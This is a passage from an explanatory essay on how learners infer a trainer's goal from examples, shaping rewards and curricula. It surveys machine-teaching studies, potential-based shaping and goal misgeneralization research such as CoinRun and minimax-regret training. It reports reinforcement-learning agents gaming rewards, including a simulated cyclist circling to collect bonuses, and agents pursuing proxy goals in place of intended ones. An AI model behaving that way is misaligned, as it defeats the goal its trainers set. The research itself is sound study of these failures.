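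An ideal teacher needs only four faces to teach this. The first is any angry face. The second is also angry but has every irrelevant feature reversed, which shows that those features don't matter. The last two are near misses, one with the wrong brows and one with the wrong mouth, which show that both features are necessary.

Few people taught like this without help, even though the researchers promised extra pay to whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples. They then gave another group step-by-step instructions based on the ideal lesson:

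| Result | No guidance | Step-by-step guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 80 | 80 |
| Gave enough examples to identify the concept | 17 | 41 |
| Did so with the fewest possible examples | 1 | 17 |
| Faces the robot classified correctly at the point where an ideal lesson would end | 39% | 82% |

The robot answered only when every remaining hypothesis agreed, so the last row shows how much the examples had determined and includes no lucky guesses. Many people who received guidance still made mistakes without noticing. In that group, 57 said they had no trouble with the instructions, but only 17 followed them perfectly. The near misses were the hardest part, because people had to remember the original face and which features they had already changed.

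Unguided teachers often changed one feature at a time. With 16 features, 14 of them irrelevant, a teacher working this way would need 14 extra angry faces to show what an ideal teacher can show with one. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that people may have been treating the robot like a human pupil, who would struggle to follow many changes at once. *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020) found a similar assumption among people who trained an image recognizer. They tended to photograph logos and labels, and many assumed the machine would read the text.

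In a second experiment with the same faces, Cakmak and Thomaz told people only to vary the positive examples as much as possible and to choose negative examples that were almost positive. This advice worked better than no guidance but not as well as the step-by-step instructions, partly because people weren't sure how many faces to show or when to stop.

In a third experiment, participants chose photographs to teach a robot to tell polar bears from other animals. The researchers told participants that the robot could compare only the colours in the images. Participants advised to choose confusing examples showed it more animals in snow, which helped. They also often chose a particular panda that looks like a polar bear to a person but wasn't especially close to one in colour. Their examples revealed what they considered similar, including distinctions that the robot couldn't represent.

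Cakmak and Thomaz stress that the unguided lessons were poor only for the learners they used and might have been ideal for others. A mismatch between teacher and learner could also mislead a pedagogical learner. Suppose it expects the second angry face to have every irrelevant feature reversed, but its teacher changes only the nose. It would conclude that the other 15 features matter, while a literal learner would conclude only that the nose doesn't matter.

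## What does step-by-step shaping reveal about the final goal?

Some behaviours are too rare for a trainer to wait for and reward. Suppose a trainer wants a pigeon to turn in a full circle. The pigeon makes a quarter turn about once a minute, but after each quarter it continues to the next only one time in ten. It would complete a half turn about every 10 minutes and a full turn about every 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours.

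The psychologist B. F. Skinner solved this problem with shaping, or the method of successive approximations. The trainer first gives the pigeon food for a quarter turn. Once quarter turns are frequent, the trainer requires a half turn instead. Animals tend to vary a response that stops earning food, so the pigeon soon makes some larger turns. The trainer rewards those, and later requires a full turn. *Curriculum Learning with a Progression Function* (Bassich, Foglino and colleagues, 2020) mentions a more ambitious case, in which Skinner used a curriculum to teach a pigeon to recognize the suits in a pack of cards.

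The quarter turn is only an intermediate step, so the goal is harder to infer. In the number game, new examples only narrowed down the possibilities, but in shaping they contradict earlier ones. A quarter turn earns food on Monday and nothing on Wednesday, so no fixed rule about which turns earn food fits both days, and a version space of fixed rules is empty. To infer the goal, the learner has to suppose that the requirement is changing and guess where the changes will end.

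### Reading a rising requirement

Suppose the pigeon has earned food for 50 quarter turns, then 30 half turns, then 20 full turns. A learner could take the goal to be whatever earned food most often, which is the quarter turn. It could go by the latest criterion, which is the full turn. Or it could follow the trend. The requirement has doubled twice, so the trainer may be working towards two full turns. Each reading can be right or wrong, depending on how the training went:

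| Training so far, when the goal is a full turn | Frequency | Latest criterion | Trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 quarter turns, 30 half turns, 20 full turns | Quarter turn | **Full turn** | Two turns |
| 50 quarter turns, 30 half turns, then an interruption | Quarter turn | Half turn | **Full turn** |
| 50 quarter turns, 30 half turns, 200 full turns, then 5 quarter turns as an easy finish | **Full turn** | Quarter turn | Smaller turns |

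The number of rewards at each stage depends mostly on how long the pigeon took to master it. Counting rewards therefore favours whatever was hard to learn, and the frequency-based algorithm that Peng and colleagues gave their virtual dog would have the same problem here. The latest criterion is a good guide to the final goal only if the training is complete and the trainer didn't finish with something easy.

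Rewarding a pigeon for larger and larger turns indicates that the trainer wants more turning, but not how much. Even the first inference can be ambiguous, because larger turns also take longer. The same rewards would fit a trainer who wanted the pigeon to keep moving for as long as possible. Seeing whether the trainer favors a quick full turn or a slow half turn would distinguish the two goals.

A learner can infer the goal better by noticing how long the requirement has stayed the same. The first two stages lasted 50 and 30 rewards, so this trainer seems to raise the requirement after about one reward in 40. If the full turn were just another step, there would be a 60 percent chance of seeing 20 rewarded full turns without a change, so a run of 20 is only weak evidence that the full turn is the goal. A run of 200 would favour that conclusion by about 158 to 1. The main alternative is that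 the trainer wants more and is waiting because the pigeon can't yet manage it.

Simple learning rules can produce the first two readings without any inference about the trainer. A learner that estimates the value of quarter turns by averaging all their past rewards would need 50 unrewarded quarter turns to halve its estimate. A learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result would need only seven. Neither rule would give the pigeon a reason to try two full turns. *Operant conditioning in Skinnerbots*, which describes a computer model of animal training, includes shifting requirements among the aspects of conditioning that simple reinforcement learning lacks.

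### A bonus for getting closer

In reinforcement learning, "shaping" usually means adding rewards for progress while the task stays the same. Suppose a simulated cyclist is rewarded only for reaching a distant goal. It might never get there by chance, so the programmer adds a small bonus for every step towards the goal.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught a simulated cyclist to balance and then to ride to a goal. The goal was 1,000 metres away, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024). In an early version, the cyclist received a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus whenever it was heading towards the goal.

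Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that potential shaping, which left the walker's best route home unchanged in the earlier example, avoids this risk. The extra reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ should have the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is the potential, a number the programmer assigns to each situation, such as minus the distance to the goal. γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward count for slightly less with each step the learner waits for it.

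On its first step, from s<sub>0</sub> to s<sub>1</sub>, the learner receives γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>). The second step brings γΦ(s<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>1</sub>), which counts γ times as much because it comes one step later. When the learner adds the two, γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) cancels out. The same happens to every situation along the way, so the total for a route of n steps is

γ<sup>n</sup>Φ(s<sub>n</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)

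If the route ends at the goal, the first term is zero because the distance is zero. If the route goes on forever but the distance stays bounded, the first term shrinks to zero because γ<sup>n</sup> does. Either way, the extra reward adds up to −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), which depends only on where the learner started, so it can't make one route better than another.

Suppose a learner is five steps from a goal worth 10 points, and γ is 0.99. It can go straight to the goal, or it can step forward and back forever. The totals, with later points discounted, are:

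| What the learner does | 1 point for each step closer, no loss for retreat | Potential-based bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goes straight to the goal | 4.9 + 9.6 = 14.5 | 5.0 + 9.6 = 14.6 |
| Steps forward and back forever | 50.3 | 5.0 |

With the simple bonus, going back and forth is worth more than three times as much as reaching the goal. With the potential-based bonus, the first step forward earns 1.04 points and the step back loses 0.95. The learner gets 5 points in bonuses whatever it does, so only the reward for reaching the goal makes a difference. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of extra reward can change the best behaviour in some environment.

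A learner that only maximizes reward can't infer anything about the goal from potential-based bonuses, at least once it has explored enough. Even if the potential Φ measured the distance to the wrong place, the best route would stay the same. For several common algorithms, these bonuses have exactly the same effect as using Φ as the learner's initial estimate of how good each situation is, which experience then corrects.

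A pedagogical learner could infer a lot more, because programmers usually give the highest potential to situations they believe are close to the goal. Suppose the cyclist finds that riding a metre east earns a bonus of 0.6 and riding a metre north earns 0.8. If the bonus measures progress towards a distant goal, the goal must be to the northeast, and the cyclist can work this out long before it gets there. With bonuses from a few other places, it could pinpoint the goal's location.

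In practice, learners can't assume that the extra rewards leave the optimal behavior unchanged. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards, which don't guarantee this.

### Trainers who use rewards as messages

Ordinary people also give rewards in a way that lets a learner collect more by going in circles. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), asked whether people use rewards as incentives or as signals that an action was correct. The two uses often look the same, but they lead to different behavior when an owner gives a dog a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. A dog that takes the biscuit to mean "that was right" will end up indoors, while one that wants as many biscuits as possible will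 keep going back to walk the path again.

In the first experiment, a virtual dog had to reach a house in the corner of a three-by-three grid by following a path round a garden. Each of 39 people saw 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Of these people, 36 gave responses that would have let a dog gain points by going round in a loop, even by their own account of which rewards and punishments a dog would accept. One loop, most of the way along the path and back through the garden, would have earned a dog an average of 1.20 points per lap.

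About 16 of the 39 people rewarded any move that stayed on the path, even when the dog was walking away from the house. Most of them had correctly described the goal beforehand. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the full route. If so, they were shaping the dog. A dog that took the reward as a description of the final goal would then have stayed outside the house.

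People reduced these rewards as a dog improved. A second experiment fixed the dog's progress in advance and had the dog walk the loop near the end. After two days of perfect performance, the loop still earned 0.67 points. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the loop earned 0.19 points, which was not clearly different from zero. Correct steps along the path still earned rewards.

Ho and colleagues then let 540 people train real learning algorithms, which appeared on screen as dogs or as a four-year-old boy. Learners that treated feedback as a message generally learned the whole task. Those that maximized reward learned to stay on the path but often didn't finish, and people didn't cut the rewards these learners were exploiting. The algorithms that were better at maximizing reward tended to be harder to train. Yet in simulations, a teacher who gave a large reward for entering the house,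 and punished walking backwards or entering the garden, taught every type of learner.

These experiments are good evidence about how people teach, but they do not show how real dogs or children interpret rewards. There is some evidence that people also expect others to read punishment as a message. In *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, people expected a punishment that communicated something but imposed no loss on the recipient to work as well as a punishment that imposed one.

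### Learners built to read the messages

A trainer's silence can convey information, just as feedback can. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), classified 227 trainers by when they responded. Most (125) usually rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, while 93 usually responded to both, six mainly punished mistakes, and three rarely responded at all.

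Their algorithm, SABL, uses Bayesian updating to estimate which action the trainer wants in each situation. It assumes that the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent with probability μ<sup>+</sup> after an action that seems correct, and stays silent with probability μ<sup>−</sup> after one that seems wrong. The chance of silence is therefore

- (1 − ε)μ<sup>+</sup> + εμ<sup>−</sup> if the action was correct
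- εμ<sup>+</sup> + (1 − ε)μ<sup>−</sup> if it was wrong

If a trainer rewards generously and seldom punishes, with ε = 0.1, μ<sup>+</sup> = 0.1 and μ<sup>−</sup> = 0.9, silence follows 18 percent of correct actions and 82 percent of wrong ones. Silence is therefore evidence that the action was wrong, by a ratio of about 4.6 to 1. It would be evidence that the action was correct if the trainer mostly punished.

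Loftin and colleagues tested SABL with people who taught an animated dog to chase rats from a cornfield. The dog learned the right response to all 12 starting positions in 53 percent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 percent for two algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward. A second version, I-SABL, inferred each trainer's habits from their feedback. In a study of amateur dog trainers, I-SABL learned the task fully in 50 percent of sessions and SABL in 23 percent. SABL had assumed that trainers would usually respond to both correct and wrong actions.

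But both versions assume that the correct action never changes, which is a poor assumption for shaping. With the numbers above, each reward for a quarter turn would favour it by 9 to 1. SABL would correctly treat the trainer's silence as evidence against the quarter turn, but after 50 rewards it would need 73 unrewarded quarter turns before it chose another action.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people judge the same behavior differently depending on how the learner behaved before. Participants trained a virtual dog to take the shortest route to a goal without crossing some green squares. For the first two rounds, they watched it behave badly, acceptably or well. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of that route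 an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been acceptable and −10.8 if it had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than what the learner usually does. Suppose a quarter turn is worth 1 point to the pigeon's trainer, a half turn 2 and a full turn 4. The advantages are:

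| What the pigeon usually does | Quarter turn | Half turn | Full turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stands still | +1 | +2 | +4 |
| Quarter turn | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| Half turn | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Full turn | −3 | −2 | 0 |

Feedback of this kind would produce shaping automatically. The quarter turn earns praise at first, then nothing, then disapproval, although the trainer's goal never changes. A learner that knew the feedback worked this way could reconcile the early and late rewards by adding back the value of its usual behaviour at the time. A pigeon that usually makes a half turn, and gets −1 for a quarter turn and +2 for a full turn, could also infer that the full turn is 3 points better than the quarter turn.

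The experiment fits this account only partly. Dogs that had already been taking the acceptable route were doing what they usually did, so their advantage was zero, but they received the harshest average response, though the difference between them and the good dogs was not statistically significant. Perhaps people expected progress and punished dogs that made none, which would be closer to Skinner's practice of no longer rewarding an approximation once the animal has mastered it.

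MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, COACH, which makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the feedback's strength. They proved that if the feedback matches the advantage, the learner ends up with behaviour that no small change would improve. They also used COACH to teach a physical robot five behaviours. An older algorithm, TAMER, treats feedback as a fixed property of each action, and it could unlearn a behaviour when the trainer stopped praising it. COACH avoids this because it changes nothing when the trainer gives no feedback. But COACH doesn't infer the trainer's goal, so if the pigeon's trainer were interrupted at the half turn, nothing would push the learner further.

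### Does starting with easy tasks help?

The order in which a trainer teaches tasks reveals something about the goal only if the trainer had a reason for choosing it. Trainers usually put easy tasks first to speed up learning, but the evidence that this works is mixed.

In 2009, Krueger and Dayan trained neural networks on a task that required them to keep track of symbols at several levels at once. Networks that first practised the components learned the task much faster than networks that started with the full version. The advantage was larger when the task required the networks to remember things for longer.

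Research on language learning has been less consistent. Elman reported in 1993 that a network could learn a small artificial grammar if it began with simple sentences but not if it saw the full range from the start. Rohde and Plaut reported in 1999 that starting small was unnecessary in their simulations and could be a disadvantage. In 2021, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur compared easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random orders for training image classifiers. On standard datasets, random order did about as well as the others or better, but easy-to-hard order helped when training time was short or some labels were wrong.

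Part of the explanation is probably how often the learner gets useful feedback. An image classifier receives the correct label even for a hard picture, so it can learn from every example. A pigeon that earns food only for full turns learns almost nothing for 17 hours. Better algorithms can also reduce the need for shaping. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* reports that, about 20 years after the original bicycle experiment, researchers showed that a single agent could learn to balance and reach the goal without shaping.

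How much a curriculum helps also depends on whether one counts only the time spent on the final task or also the time spent on earlier ones, a distinction Narvekar and colleagues make. If a curriculum cuts practice on the final task from 1,000 attempts to 300 but takes 900 attempts itself, it saves 700 attempts on the final task but adds 200 to the total. The virtual dog's human-designed curricula had the same problem when compared with random ones.

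For many neural networks, trainers have little reason to do anything but shuffle the examples, and a shuffled order gives no information about the goal. When there is a deliberate progression, the learner has to work out what is progressing. Bassich and colleagues describe a maze in which the agent starts right next to the goal and then from further and further away, while the goal stays in the same place. In the pigeon's training, by contrast, the requirement itself changes.

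The method gives each task a difficulty between 0 and 1, where 1 is the final task. In the simplest version, difficulty rises steadily for a fixed time and then stays at 1, so a long plateau marks the final task. In another version, difficulty depends on the agent's progress, so a plateau may only mean that the agent is stuck.

### Animals that drift away from the final step

Even when shaping reaches the final step, the behaviour may not last. In 1961, the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland reported that a raccoon had learned to pick up a coin and drop it into a box for food. When the Brelands required two coins, the raccoon began rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go. Pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" started dropping them on the way, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. These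 habits got worse over several weeks, even though they delayed the animals' food.

None of the three readings explains the rubbing and rooting, because the trainers had never rewarded either. The Brelands attributed both to instinct. Raccoons handle food much as this one handled the coins, and pigs root for theirs. The training had led the animals to treat the coins like food, but the trainers had not meant to convey that.

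This seems to happen even without careless timing by a human trainer. In a 1989 experiment by Midgley and colleagues, a computer tracked 15 rats with a camera and gave them food for moving closer to a slot where they had to deposit a token. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary of *Algorithmic shaping and misbehavior in the acquisition of token deposit by rats*, the computer taught the task as quickly as people do, but the rats still developed the same kind of misbehaviour.

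## When does the choice of training tasks teach the wrong goal?

The Brelands could see that their training had gone wrong because their raccoon stopped handing over its coins. A learner can also do well on every training task but have learned a different goal, which becomes apparent when the tasks change. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this in neural networks that learn by trial and error.

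CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. When researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The rewards had been correct throughout training, but because the coin was always at the right-hand end, an agent that learned to go right earned as much as one that learned to get the coin.

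The agent still picks up many coins on its way, which can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repeat of the experiment, it got the coin in 59 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have scored higher only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but gets little reward because it appears to pursue something else. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. One of their agents got stuck when they turned its view upside down. They don't count this as goal misgeneralization because the agent had lost its skills.

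In each case below from the two papers, a regularity in the training tasks made a proxy goal fit the tasks. The regularity is a curriculum artifact unless the trainer intended to teach what the last column describes.

| Regularity in the training tasks | Proxy goal | What the trainer would have to mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The coin is always at the right-hand end | Go right | Finishing the level is what matters |
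| The cheese is always in the top right corner of the maze | Go to the corner | The mouse should wait in the corner |
| There are twice as many chests as keys | Collect keys | Keys will always be scarce |
| Monsters are almost always nearby | Collect shields | Monsters will always be nearby |
| The agent's partner always knows the right route | Follow the partner | Partners are always reliable |

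The agent can't tell from the tasks alone whether a regularity is intended or accidental. Langosco and colleagues planted regularities in their levels to imitate an accident, but the levels would have looked the same if a trainer had intended those regularities.

Shah and colleagues trained agents in a game where an agent earns points for apples and loses points when a monster catches it. Shields protect the agent but earn no points. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, which usually ended before it had destroyed all the monsters. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes didn't do this, because it had encountered situations without monsters during training.

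Sometimes the regularity comes from the learner rather than from anyone's choice of tasks. In another of their games, an agent earns points by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that chopping faster always earned it more points. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back. Its early lack of skill had kept it out of situations where "chop as fast as possible" is the wrong goal.

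### How rare can distinguishing tasks be?

The CoinRun levels varied widely in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in tests.

A simple calculation shows why a small share of distinguishing tasks may or may not be enough. Suppose the proxy goal does as well as the intended goal on ordinary tasks and loses 1 point on each distinguishing task. If a fraction α of the training tasks are distinguishing (this α has nothing to do with the teacher's choosiness in earlier sections), the proxy's average loss is

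(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α

Training that gets the agent to within 0.01 points of the best possible average can't rule out the proxy when α is below 1 percent. Training to within 0.001 points would rule it out unless α was 0.1 percent or less.

A learner that kept a version space would need only one distinguishing task, because a single counterexample permanently eliminates the proxy. If α = 0.5 percent of tasks are distinguishing, it would need 200 tasks on average to encounter one. A neural network trained on 100,000 tasks would encounter about 500 distinguishing ones and could still end up pursuing the proxy, because failing all 500 lowers its average score by only 0.005.

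The calculation shows when a proxy can survive training, but not when an agent will learn it. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that depend on simpler features or are achieved more often than the intended goal. For example, collecting keys gives an agent something to do more often than opening chests does.

When two goals fit the training tasks equally well, the network's tendencies can also determine which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, although nothing in its training levels indicated that colour mattered more than shape.

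### Choosing the tasks that a proxy gets wrong

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) turned the argument about rare tasks into a theorem and proposed a remedy. Their first theorem covers the usual kind of training, which aims for a high average score on a fixed mix of tasks. In this mix, a share α of the tasks distinguish the goal from the proxy, and an agent passes training if its average score is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, some agent will pass training and still pursue the proxy perfectly afterwards. With α at 0.5 percent, this agent loses at most 0.005 points per task on average in training, but it could lose nearly a full point per task in use if almost all the tasks it meets there are distinguishing.

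The remedy is to minimize regret, the gap between the agent's score on a task and the best possible score. In minimax-regret training, an opponent chooses the mix of tasks that makes the agent's average regret largest, and the agent tries to keep that regret small. An agent that ignored the cheese and ran to the corner would then face only levels with the cheese elsewhere, so its average regret would be 1 instead of 0.005.

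By the second theorem, an agent within ε of the best result against this opponent is also within ε of the best score on any mix of tasks the opponent could have chosen. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly and have zero regret. If its worst-case regret is at most ε, it loses at most ε on every level, and so at most ε on average over any mix.

The opponent has to choose levels where the agent's regret is high, not just levels where its score is low. Even a perfect player would score low on some levels, and an opponent that favoured those would teach the agent little about its goal.

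Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small mazes, varying α from 0.001 to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison. Ordinary training, which drew levels at random from a fixed mix, needed quite a large share of distinguishing levels before the agent learned the intended goal:

| Environment | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
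| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | The cheese is elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | The cheese and the dish are apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

The 2 percent that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

They compared this with two existing methods in which a program approximates the opponent. The first, prioritized level replay, draws levels from the same fixed mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and has the agent practice on those with the highest regret. Suppose it has drawn 20,000 levels, 0.1 percent of them distinguishing, and keeps the 100 with the highest regret. If the agent is pursuing the proxy but otherwise plays well, all 20 distinguishing levels will be among those 100, so their share rises from 0.1 to 20 percent. The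 second method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the levels it keeps, so one rare level can produce many similar ones.

Both methods usually raised the share of distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization in cases where ordinary training didn't. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, they succeeded at an α of 1 percent. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible score on each level exactly, it succeeded in all three environments at every α above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000.

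The main advantage of choosing tasks by regret is that nobody has to think of the proxy beforehand, as they did with the algorithms that selected demonstrations of a reward function. A regret-seeking program only needs to detect that the agent is doing worse than it could.

But the program has to find a distinguishing level first. Prioritized replay can only repeat levels that have come up, so it often failed when distinguishing levels were very rare and couldn't help when there were none. ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even at α = 0, but only when its changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, for example by moving the cheese. In the main experiments, its changes couldn't do this.

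The program also needs good estimates of regret. In practice the best possible score on a level is unknown, so the program used the highest score the agent had achieved on that level. In Keys and Chests, an agent that wastes time on surplus keys rarely gets a high score by chance, so the program underestimates the best possible score and therefore the regret. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse there than ordinary training.

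The method relies on the rewards being correct in unusual situations, which a programmer is least likely to have checked. A mistaken reward in one level out of 1,000 would do little harm in ordinary training, but a program that selects levels for high regret might choose that level repeatedly until the agent had learned the mistake.

### What an automatic curriculum reveals about the goal

A regret-seeking program repeats a level because the agent is doing badly on it, and drops the level once the agent improves. How often the level appears therefore depends on the agent's weaknesses, as with the driving instructor who kept showing grass, and is a poor guide to what the trainer wants. Other automatic curricula favour tasks on which the learner is making progress, so how often a task appears in them is no better a guide.

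*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) provides an example. An agent plays Craftax, a game of gathering materials, making tools and fighting creatures, and a program chooses which of 256 written goals the agent practises. In the simplest version, a goal's share of practice depends on its importance to the trainer multiplied by the recent change in the agent's success rate on that goal. An exponent adjusts how much differences in this change matter. The program treats rises and falls alike, because a goal the agent is forgetting may also need practice.

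Suppose there were only four goals and the exponent was 1:

| Goal | Importance | Recent change in success, in percentage points | Share of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| Place a furnace | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| Collect one piece of wood (mastered) | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Reach the dungeon (never achieved) | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A learner that judged a goal's importance by how often it came up would rank the pickaxe and the furnace equally and ignore two goals that matter ten times as much as the pickaxe. In the experiments, though, the program chose some goals at random, so those two would still have come up occasionally.

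In one experiment, agents were judged only on whether they could get 64 pieces of wood. Agents that practised only this goal never achieved it. So Pappalardo and colleagues had a language model judge beforehand which goals would help with which others, and the program that chose the training goals used these judgments to give weight to progress on related goals. It chose smaller amounts of wood for much of the training and shifted towards 64 as the agent mastered them. Average success on the target reached 17 percent.

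The rules of the experiment reserved only 4 of every 64 choices for the target, so up to 94 percent of the practice could go to goals the trainer did not value in themselves. A learner that inferred the goal by counting how often each task appeared could have concluded that the trainer wanted 32 pieces of wood. Following the trend in the tasks, as in the pigeon's training, would at least have suggested that the trainer wanted more.

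Even when all 256 goals matter equally, the program favours those on which success is changing, so the differences in how often goals appear come entirely from the curriculum. When some goals matter more than others, frequency contains some information about what the trainer wants, but to extract it the learner would have to know its own rate of progress on each goal.

Selecting tasks by progress could even remove the ones that would correct a proxy. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) lists several methods for training language models that favour problems the learner sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If a learner solves a problem with probability p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and zero if the learner always fails. An agent that always ran past the coin would show no variance and no progress on distinguishing levels, so these methods would be unlikely to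 select them, although the agent's regret there would be as high as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that selecting for learnability might also reduce goal misgeneralization, but they knew of no study that had tested this. The effect would probably depend on whether the agent sometimes succeeded by accident.

### Can early tasks fix a proxy in place?

Starting with tasks that are too hard can teach an agent to do nothing. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analysed an agent that is penalized for effort and rewarded only when it gets close to a small target. If it starts too far away, its effort is always penalized but almost never rewarded, so it learns not to try. A good curriculum avoids this by making rewards more frequent at first.

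But easy early tasks can give an agent a lasting preference. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on one and then a second, which was sometimes the same as the first. The researchers then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object the agent reached first.

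Preferences from the first stage persisted. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still favoured blue things and diamonds. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second object.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises the value of the current object to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1, every value starts at zero, and all features are equally easy to notice, so that each increase splits evenly between colour and shape:

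| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red crosses only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamonds, then red crosses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Only 0.5 remains to be learned, and half of that goes to red again. This agent would prefer a black diamond to a black cross, although it trained on crosses last. If the trainer cared about shapes and both objects happened to be red, the shared colour would be a curriculum artifact that strengthened "go to red things" at the expense of the intended goal.

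Reversing the two stages changes the result only when the objects share a feature, and the real agents showed the same pattern. But order explained little of the overall variation, much less than what an agent had trained on before the last stage. The researchers fitted several models to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The prediction error was 0.151 for the full model, 0.153 for a version that ignored the order of the stages, 0.204 for one that used only the last stage, and 0.368 for random guessing. All the agents used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze, and the researchers trained each agent only once.

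The old preferences may have persisted because nothing in the second stage penalized them. Most of the mazes that showed this effect contained only one object, so an agent that preferred blue diamonds never had to pass one to reach a red cross. Later tasks should weaken a proxy more if they are distinguishing tasks.

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, tested such tasks on 207 people, who had to sort cartoon bugs into good and bad. A single feature, such as the shape of the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. The simple rule was in effect a proxy, and the two exceptions distinguished it from the full rule. Everyone saw each bug equally often over the course of training, and only the order differed:

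| When the exceptions came | People who used the full rule at the end | Networks that did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly late | 65% | 51% |
| Evenly throughout | 44% | 41% |
| Mostly early | 19% | 29% |

Learning the simple rule first didn't lock people into it, provided that exceptions followed. Those who saw the exceptions early tended to drift back to the simple rule as the exceptions disappeared. The first block of the late-exceptions course deliberately contained no exceptions, and a learner that took this as a message about the rule would have wrongly concluded that the rule had none.

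Some of the difference came from which bugs the learners had seen most recently. When Rubruck and colleagues gave the networks a final block with the usual mix of bugs, the harm from seeing exceptions early disappeared, but most of the benefit from seeing them late remained.

In a second experiment with 1,027 people, practising a simple rule first did make the proxy harder to abandon. Some participants began with a one-feature rule on different bugs, while others began with a rule that combined two features. When the exceptions were spread evenly, 42 percent of the first group and 51 percent of the second were using the full rule by the last block of training. Introducing the exceptions gradually more than offset the effect of the simple practice, with 79 percent of the first group and 73 percent of the second using the full rule.

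Too much training on early experience can also damage a network's ability to learn. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that training too much on an agent's first few interactions could ruin the rest of its learning, even though the later data was good enough to learn from. According to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers now mostly attribute such problems to measurable changes in the network, such as neurons that stop responding. Resetting some of the weights can help. A network in this state might keep a proxy goal because it can no longer learn a better one.

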